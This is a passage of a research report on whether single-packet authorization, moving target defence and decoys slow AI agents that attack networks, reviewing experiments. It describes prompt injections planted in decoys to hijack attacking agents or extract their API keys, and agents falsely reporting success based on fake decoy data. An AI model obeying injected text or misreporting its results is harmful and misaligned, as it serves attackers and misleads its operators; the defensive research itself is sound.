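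The Cloud Security Alliance cites past attacks to support its case, but some support it better than others. In August 2025 attackers began exploiting a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use for finance and administration. Exploiting the flaw required no login, and the Alliance argues that NHP would have kept attackers from finding and reaching the affected systems. That is plausible for an installation that only employees use. The Alliance also cites the 2023 attacks on MOVEit, a file-transfer product, but many customers used it to exchange files with outside organizations, each of which would have needed its own client program and keys. Another of its examples, the 2021 flaw in the logging software Log4j, could affect a hidden machine if a public website passed an attacker's text to that machine's logs.

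These are arguments about what would have happened, not measurements. The agent tests by AISI and by Liu and colleagues don't settle the question either, because the agents started with access to the network or the application. A fair trial would have the same agent attack the same company twice, once with the remote login open and once with it behind SPA. The company would also need staff laptops, a public website and suppliers, because the trial would overstate SPA's benefit if the agent had no other way in.

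### Shared addresses and stolen keys

The firewall rule admits an address, and homes, offices and hotels usually share one public address among all their devices. If an employee sends an SPA packet from a hotel, every guest on the same connection can reach port 22 for the next 30 seconds. An attacker there can catch the opening with a script that tries the port once a second. The attacker still faces the SSH login, but can reach any flaw in the SSH software while the port is open.

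NHP has the same problem. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that the protected server also require a token that only the authenticated computer holds, or that companies use IPv6, which can give each device its own address. Even if the server requires a token, the other guests could still open a connection to it, so the code that checks the token must be secure.

An AI agent can get in more directly by taking over an authorized user's laptop. In Cipherdyne's quick-start example, fwknop saves both keys in a file in the user's home folder, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. The agent can read that file and send valid packets. Without the keys, it can wait for the user to connect and then use the open session. The administrator can limit the damage by giving each user separate keys and listing the ports each may open. Then one theft doesn't expose every service, and the administrator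 can replace the stolen keys without disrupting other users.

### Flaws in the gateway

The software that decides who gets in can have flaws of its own. *Multiple Security Vulnerabilities in Fwknop* (2018), from the security firm IOActive, describes two errors in versions of fwknop before 2.0.3. In both cases, the server copied part of a request into a fixed space in memory without checking that it would fit. Someone with a modified client could use this to crash the server and possibly run code on it. *CVE-2012-4434* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a flaw with similar effects, fixed in the same release, and rates its severity 8.8 out of 10.

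The attacker needed valid keys to exploit these flaws, because the errors were in code that runs after authentication. But the flaws made a stolen laptop much more dangerous, since keys that should only have opened one port could have given the thief control of the program that manages the firewall.

Commercial remote-access gateways have had worse flaws because they answer strangers with a login page. In January 2024, attackers combined two flaws in Ivanti's Connect Secure, a widely used gateway, to run commands on it without logging in, and the US government ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the product. That April, Palo Alto Networks warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in GlobalProtect, the remote-access feature of its firewalls, to take full control of the firewalls without a password. Putting SPA in front of such a gateway would have stopped strangers' attacks from reaching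 it, but would also have added another program to keep updated.

### Lockouts and public services

When a connection fails, a silent port gives a legitimate user no more information than it gives an attacker. An employee in a hotel can't tell whether the key is wrong, the hotel is blocking the packet or the server is down. SPA programs that check timestamps may reject a genuine packet if the two computers' clocks disagree. If the server program crashes, the port stays closed to everyone, so Cipherdyne recommends a monitor that restarts the program automatically. Under NHP, an outage of the central server can cut off every hidden service unless the company runs a spare. On slow satellite or mobile links, the port may close again before the user connects.

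Administrators usually keep an emergency way in, often the cloud provider's web console. An attacker who steals the password to that console doesn't need the hidden port.

Single-packet authorization takes more work as the number of users grows. A firm of a dozen architects, each with a laptop and a phone, has 24 devices to set up, and somebody has to cancel the keys when a device is lost or an employee leaves. fwknop's server doesn't run on Windows, so a firm with a Windows file server also needs a Linux machine in front of it. This is manageable for remote logins and administration pages that a few known people use, but much harder for a service that hundreds of outside clients need.

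Port knocking and SPA can't hide services that have to accept connections from strangers. A shop's website has to load for new customers who don't have a key, and a mail server has to accept messages from senders it has never dealt with. Neither technique protects programs that connect to the Internet from inside the network, such as an employee's web browser. The architecture firm can hide its file server, but its website, incoming mail and employees' browsers are still exposed.

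## Does moving addresses and paths slow an attacker that can scan again?

Moving target defense (MTD) makes an attacker's scan results go out of date, but an AI agent can scan again with almost no effort. MTD therefore helps only if addresses and paths change again before the attacker has used the latest scan.

### How users find a system that moves

Address shuffling gives a host a new network address at intervals. Port hopping keeps the address but changes the port number at which a service listens (analysed in Luo, Wang and Cai, 2014, *Effectiveness of Port Hopping as a Moving Target Defense*). Path randomization changes the route that packets take through the network's switches, but not the address or port.

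Suppose the architecture firm shuffles its file server among 256 addresses. The simplest way is to change the server's own address, but each change disconnects everyone using it, because a connection works only between two fixed addresses. Clark, Sun and Poovendran, in *Effectiveness of IP Address Randomization in Decoy-Based Moving Target Defense*, treat this disruption as a drawback that the defender has to weigh against the benefit of moving.

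*Random Host Mutation for Moving Target Defense*, by Al-Shaer, Duan and Jafarian, describes a design that avoids most of the disruption. The server keeps one permanent address, but the rest of the network sees only a temporary one, and a gateway in front of the server translates between the two. Staff connect by name. When a laptop asks the domain name system (DNS) for the server's address, the gateway intercepts the answer and inserts the current temporary address, with an expiry time that matches the next change. Sessions already open keep the old address until they end.

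A large network has several gateways, which all need the current addresses. They share a secret key and a counter that goes up by one at every change. Each gateway puts the key and the counter through a cryptographic hash function, divides the result by the number of available addresses and uses the remainder to pick one. All the gateways therefore compute the same address without announcing it, and nobody without the key can predict the next one.

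An attacker can look up the name too. Al-Shaer and colleagues expect scanners to avoid this, because DNS queries make them easier to detect and because they may not know every host's name. Their design also lets only authorized users reach the moving hosts. These obstacles don't matter much to an intruder on an employee's laptop, which has permission to use the server and looks it up every day. Shuffling protects the firm's public website even less, because DNS has to give its current address to anyone who asks.

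### Why shuffling at most doubles a blind search

Now suppose that the attacker doesn't know the name and has to try addresses one at a time. The server is at one of *N* addresses. If it stays put, the attacker can cross off each address after trying it. The attacker is equally likely to find the server on any probe from the first to the *N*th, so the search takes (1 + 2 + … + *N*)/*N* = (*N* + 1)/2 probes on average.

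If the server moves to a random address after every probe, the attacker gains nothing by ruling out addresses it has already tried. Each probe has a 1/*N* chance of success, so the search takes *N* probes on average. That is 2*N*/(*N* + 1) times the average for a server that stays put, or just under double. At 10,000 probes a second, searching a network of 65,536 addresses takes an average of 6.6 seconds instead of 3.3. If the server moves less often, the gain is smaller.

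The defender does somewhat better against an attacker who wants to be certain. *N* probes are sure to find a stationary server. A moving server escapes each probe with probability 1 − 1/*N*, so it escapes all *N* with probability (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*, which is about 37% for any large *N*. That gives the attacker a 63% chance of finding it. Raising the chance to 99% takes about 4.6*N* probes, or 30 seconds in the same network.

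The twofold limit comes from a 2011 paper. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight) analyzes programs that rearrange their own memory so that attackers can't predict where anything is. The same arithmetic applies to networks. The paper cites an attack on a web server whose memory layout also had 65,536 possibilities. The attack took 216 seconds on average, and rearranging the memory after every guess would have stretched that to about seven minutes at most.

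Al-Shaer and colleagues derived the 37% figure for address shuffling. They also noted that shuffling has no effect on a scanner that picks addresses at random and may repeat itself. Such a scanner doesn't rule out addresses it has already tried, so shuffling doesn't undo any of its progress.

The factor of two applies only when the attacker is looking for one particular machine. If *v* hosts have the same flaw and the attacker can use any of them, the average search takes (*N* + 1)/(*v* + 1) probes when they stay put and *N*/*v* when they move. With two such hosts, moving lengthens the search by about 50%. With ten it adds 10%, and with a hundred only 1%. *Analysis of Network Address Shuffling as a Moving Target Defense* (Carroll, Crouse and colleagues, 2014) reached a compatible conclusion using probability models, simulations and recorded traffic. It found shuffling acceptable when a large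 address space contains few vulnerable systems, though with drawbacks for legitimate users.

The size of the address space protects a host much more than movement does. Al-Shaer and colleagues report that a moving host escapes about 80% of the time when the scanner can cover only a quarter of the addresses. A stationary host would escape 75% of the time, because the scanner misses three quarters of the addresses. By the formula above, a constantly moving host escapes 78% of the time, so movement adds about three percentage points.

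Port hopping can enlarge the space an attacker has to search. If the firm's server moves among 256 addresses and 65,536 ports, there are 16.8 million combinations. At 10,000 probes a second, finding the server takes 14 minutes on average without movement and 28 with it. But this holds only if the attacker has to guess the address and port together. If the server answers a ping, the attacker can find the address first, in at most 256 probes, and then try its ports. The whole search takes under seven seconds if nothing moves during it. Evans and colleagues similarly point out that the difficulties of combined defences multiply only if the attacker cannot test each defence separately.

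### Knowledge that expires between steps

Moving target defense (MTD) works poorly against blind search because the attacker needs only one lucky probe. It helps more when an attacker has to collect several pieces of information and use them together.

Evans and colleagues give the example of a secret four-byte key that an attacker can guess one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker can find a key that never changes within 1,024 guesses. If the key changes after every four guesses, the attacker has to get four right in a row, a one in 4.3 billion chance. The improvement shrinks quickly if the key changes less often, because the attacker then has time for some wrong guesses.

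Attackers also collect scan reports for later use. Al-Shaer and colleagues ran 100 Nmap scans over 90 minutes on a network of 65,536 addresses in which 10 to 20% of the hosts moved. When they compared the reports with the hosts' actual addresses, at most 3% were correct. That would ruin a target list compiled one day for use the next, but it would hinder an attacker much less if it broke into each host as soon as the host replied. Evans and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that software can often build the attack automatically from the result of a probe, so the defender has only about two network round trips in which to move.

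AI agents are slow by that standard when they reason between actions. In Liu and colleagues' tests on company networks, a step took at least 10 seconds on average (85 minutes for at most 500 steps). If the firm's server changes address every 10 seconds, an agent that reads a scan report and then types in an address will often be too late. The agent can avoid this by writing a short script that scans and attacks in one go, or by using the server's name instead of its address. Once the agent has opened a session, the gateway keeps the old address working for it, as it does for staff.

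### Ten seconds against thirty

Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how the frequency of path changes affects a complete attack in *MTD-Playground*. They emulated a small company network with a public web server, an internal application server, a database and an employee's workstation, connected by four switches. The network used software-defined networking (SDN), in which one central controller writes the forwarding rules for every switch. The controller picked a new random path between the machines every 10, 20 or 30 seconds. The attacker was outside the network and wanted to copy data from the database. It knew that the network changed, but not when or how.

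Farhad and colleagues compared three attacks. In one, the attacker uses a flaw to run commands on the web server, then has to find and break into the application server, and then the database. Another uses server-side request forgery, which means tricking the web server into sending requests to the application server on the attacker's behalf, so the attacker has one machine fewer to find. The last begins with a stolen password for the web server. They report these success rates:

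| Attack | No changes | Every 30 s | Every 20 s | Every 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands through a flaw | 100% | 54% | 36% | 4% |
| Request forgery | 100% | 73% | 60% | 20% |
| Stolen password | 100% | 64% | 49% | 16% |

The drop from 54–73% to 4–20% is weaker evidence for fast movement than it looks, because Farhad and colleagues calculated the rates from equations. They ran the attacks on the testbed and list the rates among their measured results, but an appendix explains the calculation, and every figure in the table matches the equations' output.

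The formula gives the chance that the attacker's information is still correct when the attack begins to work, which Farhad and colleagues call reconnaissance accuracy:

accuracy = (*T* − reconnaissance time − exploit time) / *T*

Here *T* is the time between changes, and the accuracy is zero if the formula gives a negative number. The formula makes sense if the attacker starts at a random moment and has to finish before the next change. If two steps each need fresh information, the success rate is the accuracy squared.

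Farhad and colleagues assumed that reconnaissance takes 3 seconds and the exploit takes 5. With changes every 10 seconds, the accuracy is (10 − 8)/10 = 20%, and squaring it gives the 4% in the table. Request forgery needs fresh information only once, so its rate isn't squared and stays at 20%. For the stolen password, they cut the exploit time to 3 seconds because logging in is quick. This raises the accuracy to 40%, and squaring it gives 16%.

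The result therefore depends heavily on the attacker's assumed speed. With the same 10-second changes, an attacker who needs 2 seconds instead of 8 succeeds 64% of the time instead of 4%. By this formula, an attacker who needs more than 10 seconds never succeeds, so an AI agent that reasons for 15 seconds between scanning and attacking would always fail. The same agent could succeed if it wrote a script that did both steps in less than 10 seconds.

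The formula also assumes that a new path makes the attacker's information useless. That is reasonable for address shuffling, but path randomization leaves the application server's address unchanged, and a packet sent there should arrive by whichever route is current. The testbed carried ordinary traffic through every change without interruption, so it isn't clear why an attacker who already knows the address would have to find the server again.

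Even if the rates were right, a low success rate per attempt would not stop an attacker who keeps trying. At 4%, an attacker gets in after 25 attempts on average. Allowing for repeated scans, Farhad and colleagues estimate that the attack through a flaw takes 311 seconds with changes every 10 seconds and 63 seconds with none. The changes make the attack about five times as long but add only about four minutes. They would help more if attempts could set off alarms. If each attempt also had a 10% chance of setting off an alarm that ended the attack, the attacker would get in 29% of the time at the 4% rate and 84% of the time at the 54% rate.

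The testbed's timings are better evidence, and they show a smaller effect. With changes every 10 seconds, scans that had taken 15 to 17 seconds took about 20. In the attack that exploited a flaw, copying the stolen data took 13.7 seconds instead of 2.5. The test doesn't show whether the slowdown would be proportional for a larger theft.

### Moving when there is a reason to

Moving addresses or paths on a timer disturbs the network even when nobody is attacking it. Plaka, Asplund and Nadjm-Tehrani (2026), in *Moving Target Defense in SDN-enabled EV Charging Networks*, describe a system that makes changes only after detecting an attack. They designed it for electric-car chargers, which stay connected to a management server for hours. They think changing addresses on a schedule would keep breaking those connections, causing the kind of disruption an attacker might want.

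The tested attack slowly fills a switch's table of forwarding rules, which holds 1,000 entries, until messages from the chargers no longer get through. The attacker spent 13 minutes scanning for chargers, one minute working out how long the switch keeps unused rules, and 50 minutes filling the table, for a total of 64 minutes. Without the defence, three of the ten chargers went offline.

With the defence, the controller detects that the table is full and compares the addresses in it with the management server's list of authenticated chargers. It deletes the rules for addresses that aren't on the list, blocks the attacker's address and gives each charger a new one from a pool of more than 65,000. The response took 17.9 milliseconds, and no charger went offline. Deleting the rules and blocking the attacker dealt with the immediate attack. The new addresses help if the attacker comes back from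 a different address, because its old scan lists addresses the chargers no longer use.

Plaka and colleagues estimate that finding the chargers again would take about 4.6 days if the attacker tried every address in the pool at one probe every six seconds, the slow pace that had kept the attack unnoticed. At 10,000 probes a second, trying them all would take under seven seconds. But each probe in this network also adds a forwarding rule, so a fast scan would fill the table almost at once and trigger the defence. After shuffling, the attacker must therefore scan slowly or be detected, whereas in an unmonitored network it could scan quickly without being noticed.

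*LLM* (Li, 2026) describes a system meant to move hosts away from the addresses an attacker will scan next. The title is short for "LSTM look-ahead moving target defense", not "large language model". The system treats any probe to an unused address as suspicious and predicts the attacker's next probe with an LSTM, a small neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence. It also moves every host at a fixed interval, 10 seconds by default, whether or not anyone is scanning.

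Li tested the system on eight hosts in a block of 256 addresses, using simulated scans and Nmap. Against a scanner that switched between patterns, it avoided more probes than Al-Shaer and colleagues' method or the method in *FRVM* (Sharma, Kim and colleagues, 2018), which changes ports as well as addresses. Against purely random scans, it did no better than Al-Shaer and colleagues' method, as the twofold limit would suggest, because a random scan has no pattern to predict. An attacker can avoid being predicted by shuffling the order of the addresses it scans, as ZMap already does.

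### When moving makes things worse

Movement can also help the attacker. In *Simulation-based Evaluation of Dynamic Attack and Defense in Computer Networks* (doctoral thesis, Free University of Berlin, 2021), Bajic compared several defences in a simulated company network. One was virtual machine migration, in which the defender moves a virtual machine (a complete computer that runs as software on shared hardware) from one physical machine to another. Bajic found that migration may reduce security, although researchers often recommend it.

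Bajic compares the attacker to a hunter who sits in one place and waits for a deer to walk past. An intruder who controls one physical machine would have to search for a valuable virtual machine that stayed in one place. If the defender keeps moving virtual machines around, a valuable one may eventually land on the machine the intruder controls.

The results also depended on the network, so Bajic ran the simulations on 500 different generated networks, with defences that included address shuffling and periodic resets of virtual machines. The larger experiment confirmed the finding about migration and showed further effects that the single network hadn't. Bajic warns against drawing general conclusions from one setting, and the same objection can be made to a test like Farhad and colleagues', which used one small network with one route to the database.

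### What moving costs the defender

The load on the equipment is modest in small tests. In Farhad and colleagues' network, changes every 10 seconds raised the controller's processor use from 7.6% to 14.9% and its memory use from 21% to 37%. The delay between the outside and the web server rose from 5.2 to 9.1 milliseconds, which a person wouldn't notice. Data moved faster on every path, by up to 31%. The cause is uncertain, because Farhad and colleagues attribute the increase to forwarding rules that skip a switch, but their table shows the same number of hops with and without MTD. In Li's tests, bandwidth fell by about 3% during scans and almost no packets were lost.

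Larger networks have problems that a testbed with a handful of hosts doesn't reveal. Al-Shaer and colleagues' method needs a pool of unused addresses at least twice as large as the moving hosts require, which is hard to find among public IPv4 addresses. Routers also need routes to the new addresses. In a simulated network of 10,000 hosts, updating the routes took up to four minutes, far too long when addresses change every 10 seconds. To avoid this delay, the method assigns each host a range of addresses, which changes slowly, and moves the host quickly within that range. Short expiry times on DNS answers also make every user's computer look up addresses more often.

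Van Leeuwen, Stout and Urias, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, warn that MTD also complicates the network for administrators, makes faults harder to trace and can lengthen outages. If the architecture firm's administrator finds a suspicious address in yesterday's log, they must first work out which machine had that address at the time. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to IP Address* concludes that because frequent changes slow down real users, they are worthwhile only against an attacker who scans many hosts.

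### Moving targets and AI agents

None of these experiments used an AI agent as the attacker. Al-Shaer and colleagues and Li used scanning tools and simulations, Farhad and colleagues followed predefined steps, and Plaka and colleagues used a script. Language models were used only for defence. In *Toward Intelligent and Secure Cloud*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had them choose and carry out responses to attempts to overload cloud services.

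A script with a fixed target address fails when the server moves, but an AI agent can read the error, scan again and work out that addresses are changing. Writing a loop that repeats a scan is much easier than what models did to beat AISI's hardened network. Weaker agents might do worse, especially if they keep trying outdated addresses from old scan reports in their notes.

The extra scans themselves would cost little. If moving addresses and paths forced an agent to read 50 more scan reports of 5,000 tokens each, reading them would cost about 21 cents at the older Anthropic models' rate, as long as the agent kept only the latest report in its notes.

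## Do decoys keep AI agents away from real systems?

Decoys give an AI agent more findings to interpret, which is the resource-intensive part of its work. They can also help protect a public website, which its owner can't hide or put out of reach.

Decoys can help in three ways. Prevention means the attack no longer works. Diversion means the attacker spends time, or uses a working attack, on something other than the real system. Detection means the defender learns about the attack. If a decoy only diverts an agent, the real system still has the flaw, and the agent may come back to it.

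### Three places to put a decoy

Suppose the architecture firm's website has a page where clients search for their drawings. The page has an SQL injection flaw, so the server will run database commands that a visitor types into the search box. A developer also forgot to remove an old debug page that shows the database password to anyone who opens it.

The firm could put lures beside these flaws, such as a fake maintenance login mentioned in a comment in the website's code. Ordinary visitors don't read the code, so anyone who tries the login is suspect. But the search page still has its flaw, so the lure protects the database only while the agent pursues the lure instead of the flaw.

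The firm puts decoys where an attacker has to look. It replaces the real password on the debug page with a honeytoken, which is a fake password. An attacker who follows that route finds only the fake, and using it raises an alarm.

The firm could also run a shadow copy of the website. A program in front of both sites monitors what visitors send. Once a visitor behaves like an attacker, the program sends their requests to the copy, which has the same flaw in its search page but only invented drawings in its database.

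### Traps for the models of 2024

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, one of the first decoy systems aimed at language models. Mantis places an easily hacked file server or login page next to the real services. When an agent breaks into the decoy, the decoy's reply contains a prompt injection, text written so that the model treats it as an instruction. One version got the agent to run a command that gave the defender control of the attacker's machine. Another sent the agent into an endless tree of fake folders with names such as "credentials_dump".

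Agents captured the target in 60% to 100% of runs without Mantis and in less than 3% with it. Pasquini and colleagues chose three very easy practice machines because a decoy has little time to work when an agent can exploit the real flaw in a few steps. But the agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind current ones.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) relies less on prompt injection. Its tool, CHeaT, plants misleading text in files, web pages and logs, such as a log entry recording that an update has fixed all known flaws. Other texts exploit how models search. In 20 trials, the agent PentestGPT consistently followed a trail of 250 nested folders to the bottom. CHeaT can also plant a password containing special characters that a person and a model copy differently, so the defender can tell which of them used it.

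Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted ten of these texts on each of 11 practice machines. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times and never got in, which they report as a 100% success rate for the defence. But their results show that PentestGPT also failed every attempt to break into four of the machines when no texts were planted, so the defence could be tested only on the other seven.

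*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models broke into exactly as many applications with fixed lures of this kind as without them. The test used 13 lures based on CHeaT and Mantis. The agents ignored six because they had nothing to do with what the agents were trying at the time, and dropped five others after one or two checks. For example, one lure claimed that the server had an account called "LLM" with a weak password, but the agent didn't find it in the server's list of accounts. The remaining two lures relied on text tricks, which the agents recognized.

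The test isn't quite fair to Mantis. Mantis waits until the agent has broken into a decoy before it sends the prompt injection, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues turned the lures into web-page comments and similar text that was there from the start. Still, the test is good evidence that a false note in a web page no longer stops a capable agent.

### A fake server that grows as the agent explores

Wang, Zhao and colleagues built AgentSnare, which adds pointers to a fake maintenance login in several places where attackers look, including page comments and robots.txt, a file that tells search engines which pages to skip. The login requires no password and leads to a fake server. When the agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model invents one that fits what the agent has been looking for, such as a settings file with the address and login of an internal database. A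 conventional program checks the new file against everything the agent has already seen, then stores it so that the contents are the same if the agent opens it again.

The test used 15 randomly chosen tasks from CVE-Bench, a collection of real web applications with known critical flaws and a program that checks whether an attack worked. Four models attacked each application three times, with up to 200 actions per run. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tested two honeypots, Cowrie, which has fixed contents, and HoneyLLMd, which uses a language model to write its replies. Both had the same pointers as AgentSnare. The table shows how many of the 15 real applications each model exploited at least once:

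| Attacker's model | No defence | Fixed lures | Cowrie | HoneyLLMd | AgentSnare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| All four (of 60) | 29 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 0 |

The agents could reach the real flaws the whole time, so AgentSnare diverted the attacks without preventing them. About half of the agents' actions went to the decoy, but that alone probably doesn't explain a fall from 29 to zero, because the agents still had many actions left for the real application. The decoy's false signs of success seem to matter more. The agents claimed 724 times that they had completed the task, and 648 of those claims relied on evidence from the decoy.

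An attacker who checked the stolen data, or allowed the agent more than 200 actions, might therefore do better. Most of the evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3, because the other two models rarely succeeded even without a defence.

A smaller test suggests that consistent replies are important. A fifth model exploited 6 of the 15 applications when they were undefended. It still exploited 4 when GPT-6 Luna, a stronger model than AgentSnare's own, generated the replies with no program to keep them consistent. With the program, it exploited 1. With so few applications, the difference between 4 and 1 could be chance.

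### A trap next to an easy flaw

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested a similar idea and found a much smaller effect. The application had a real SQL injection flaw at one web address and, at another, a trap that adapted its replies to the agent's behaviour. If the agent kept probing, the trap requested an API key, the secret code that gives the agent access to its language model. If the agent found the key on its own machine and sent it, the defender would have a credential from the attacker's system.

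Eight agent programs attacked the application three times with each of two models, for a total of 48 runs per defence. Successful runs fell from 46 (95.8%) without a defence to 38 (79.2%) with AgentTrap. Two programs running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, CAI and PentestAgent, accounted for five of the eight successes lost. Agents running on Claude models succeeded in 17 of 18 runs without the trap and 16 of 18 with it.

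The trap obtained a key in nine runs, all from CAI and PentestAgent. Three programs running on Claude models recognized the request as an attempt to steal the key and refused. Another program, Strix, ran its tools in an isolated environment without access to the key, so the trap could not obtain the key even if it fooled the model.

Much of the difference between AgentTrap's and AgentSnare's results probably comes from how easy the real flaws were to exploit. Agents succeeded in almost every run against AgentTrap's application when it was undefended, but the four models in AgentSnare's test exploited only 29 of 60 targets, even with three tries at each. An agent that quickly finds a working attack has little reason to spend time on anything else. AgentSnare is also designed to keep the agent exploring, whereas AgentTrap is designed to get a key out of it.

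### Making a lure expensive to check

Wang, Zhao and colleagues say the older lures failed because they never change. Results from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, point to a different explanation. Their lures don't change either, but they work because an agent can't dismiss them without much effort.

The lures are fake flaws in a program's source code. In 300 sample runs, agents needed about 11 times as much effort to check a suspected flaw as to suspect it, and they suspected more flaws than they could check. A good lure therefore has to look worth checking and take a lot of effort to rule out.

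Zhang and colleagues do this with a condition that no input can meet. In one version, the dangerous code runs only if the square of the input leaves the remainder *A* when divided by a number *N*. The defender makes *N* by multiplying two secret prime numbers and chooses *A* so that no square leaves that remainder. For example, *N* could be 77 (7 × 11) and *A* could be 6. A square that left a remainder of 6 when divided by 77 would also leave 6 when divided by 7. But squares divided by 7 leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4, so the dangerous code never runs. The defender can make the same check with very large primes, but an agent that sees only *N* and *A* has no known fast way to do so.

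Across 33 software projects and five models, agents with a fixed budget found 39 to 60% fewer real flaws. They spent 31 to 52% of the tokens they wrote on the fakes. To spend as many tokens on the real code as before, an attacker would need about 1.4 to 2.1 times the budget, which isn't much at current prices. The method protects only source code that the defender can change before the attacker reads it, so it wouldn't help the architecture firm if the firm ran a popular program that anyone can download without the fakes.

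### Moving the attacker to a copy

A lure works only if the agent chooses to follow it, but a router can divert the agent regardless of its choices. Roh, Ryu and colleagues tested this kind of diversion with shadow copies in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026). They credit the idea to earlier work, including a 2005 design that sent suspicious traffic to a monitored copy of the protected service.

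Before any attack, an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's code and lists up to ten places where it expects attacks. A second agent plans fake pages, hints and honeytokens. This costs a little over $2 and takes 7 to 16 minutes per application. During an attack, the basic version runs without a language model, and a fixed program called the router labels each visitor as normal, suspect or confirmed.

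A visitor becomes suspect after sending text typical of an attack, such as database commands in a search box, or after asking for five missing pages within 20 requests. Suspects still reach the real application. A visitor becomes confirmed after using a honeytoken, opening a fake page or sending attack text to one of the places on the list. The router sends that request and every later one from that visitor to the copy, which has its own network, storage and fake secret.

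Roh and colleagues tested two attackers. One was Claude Opus 4.8, and the other was ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have also used in real intrusions, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used the 40 critical tasks in CVE-Bench and then 20 new tasks that they hadn't used to design the defence. Each attacker tried each task once per configuration, with these results for the basic version:

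| Attacker and tasks | Real break-ins, undefended | Real break-ins, defended | Attacks that worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

An extended version had more rules for confirming attackers and a language model that added decoys during the attack. It cut Claude Opus 4.8's break-ins to 1 of 40 and kept ARTEX's at zero. ARTEX's attacks worked on the copy in 21 of the 40 tasks and 14 of the 20 new ones. Across both versions, they worked on the copy in 61 of 120 tasks, about half. Without the defense, ARTEX had succeeded in 35 of 60. Many of its attacks still worked, but the defense diverted them to the copy.

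The router usually acted quickly. In the basic version, it confirmed ARTEX after a median of five or six requests, which took 20 to 27 seconds. This was more because ARTEX tried many things than because the planning agent knew where the flaws were. The lists named the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of the 39 CVE-Bench plans. When they missed it, the router generally caught ARTEX attacking another listed place or opening a decoy. In one run, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to a nonexistent upload page before it opened a decoy and the router confirmed it. A more careful attacker might have reached the real flaw first.

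The evidence has several gaps. Nine of ARTEX's 40 CVE-Bench tasks had no valid run with the basic defence, mostly because ARTEX broke the test's rules by using a web tool. Roh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same tasks they had used to develop the defence. They also didn't test simply blocking an attacker once the router had confirmed it, which would protect the real application too. Sending the attacker to a copy may keep it busy for longer, because a blocked attacker knows to try another way in, but they didn't measure that advantage.

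The copy can also give the attacker false results. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 defended tasks, and in 20 of those it had no working attack. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in its 80 defended runs.

### Coming back with a new identity

The router has to recognize the same attacker from one request to the next. In the experiment this was easy, because all the attacker's traffic arrived through a separate entrance. On the Internet, the router would have to identify the attacker by address or login session. An agent can change its address by renting another server, and it can start a new session by deleting a cookie. The router would then treat it as a new, normal visitor.

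How much this helps the attacker depends on the list of expected attacks. If the vulnerable page is on the list and the router recognizes the attack text, the first attack from the new address also goes to the copy. If the page isn't on the list, as in 17 of the 39 plans, the attack may reach the real application before anything prompts the router to confirm the visitor.

The copy could make this easier. It has the same flaw as the real application, so an agent could spend hours there getting its attack to work, then change address and send only the finished version. If exploiting the flaw takes only one or two requests, the router would have little chance to catch the agent. The agent would give itself away again if it reused a honeytoken. Roh and colleagues didn't test any of this, and they say their most exposed assumption is that the client can be recognized.

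The router could also wrongly confirm one of the architecture firm's clients as an attacker. The client would then stay on the fake website and might upload drawings that never reached the firm. In 117 defended runs, the router never confirmed a harmless program that browsed the site, although it twice marked the program as suspect. But that program only followed links, whereas real clients also log in, search and upload files.

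### Bait where the leak used to be

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compared decoys with fixing the flaw, which none of the tests described so far did. It used a simulated records service with a debug page that leaked a real access key.

In an initial test, Ghifiardi left the leak in place and put decoys beside it, including a backup file with a fake key. A model with 9.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, read the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. It did the same when the decoys adapted to the attacker. Each setup was run only once, which is too few to measure an effect, but the outcome fits AgentTrap's result. The agent already had an easy way in, so it had no need to explore.

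The main test had 60 sessions with an even smaller model of 4 billion parameters. With the real key on the debug page, the agent stole the records in all 20 sessions. It stole them in none of the 20 sessions with the page removed, and none of the 20 with a fake key in place of the real one. In 19 of the fake-key sessions, the agent used the key and the system cut it off. Removing the real key was therefore enough to prevent the thefts, and the fake key added detection.

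This is consistent with the results for AgentSnare and the shadow copies. Those tests left the real flaw in place, as if the defender didn't know about it, so diverting the agent could reduce the harm. Ghifiardi's service had one planted weakness, and the agent's instructions specified which pages to try, so after the repair there was no harm left for the bait to prevent.

A real network may have a second, undiscovered flaw. If 19 of 20 agents took the bait before finding that flaw, and the defender permanently blocked them, only one in 20 would have a chance to exploit it. But larger models may be less likely to take the bait when it is a key on a debug page, and a blocked agent could try again from a new address.

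An alarm can trigger a response quickly. In a separate test on Google's cloud, the attacker already held a valid key when it logged in to a honeypot. The system refused that key within about 0.3 seconds of the login, while another client still completed all 100 of its requests. But the system can't react until the agent touches the decoy. When several agents attacked together, three of them used the fake key 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it.

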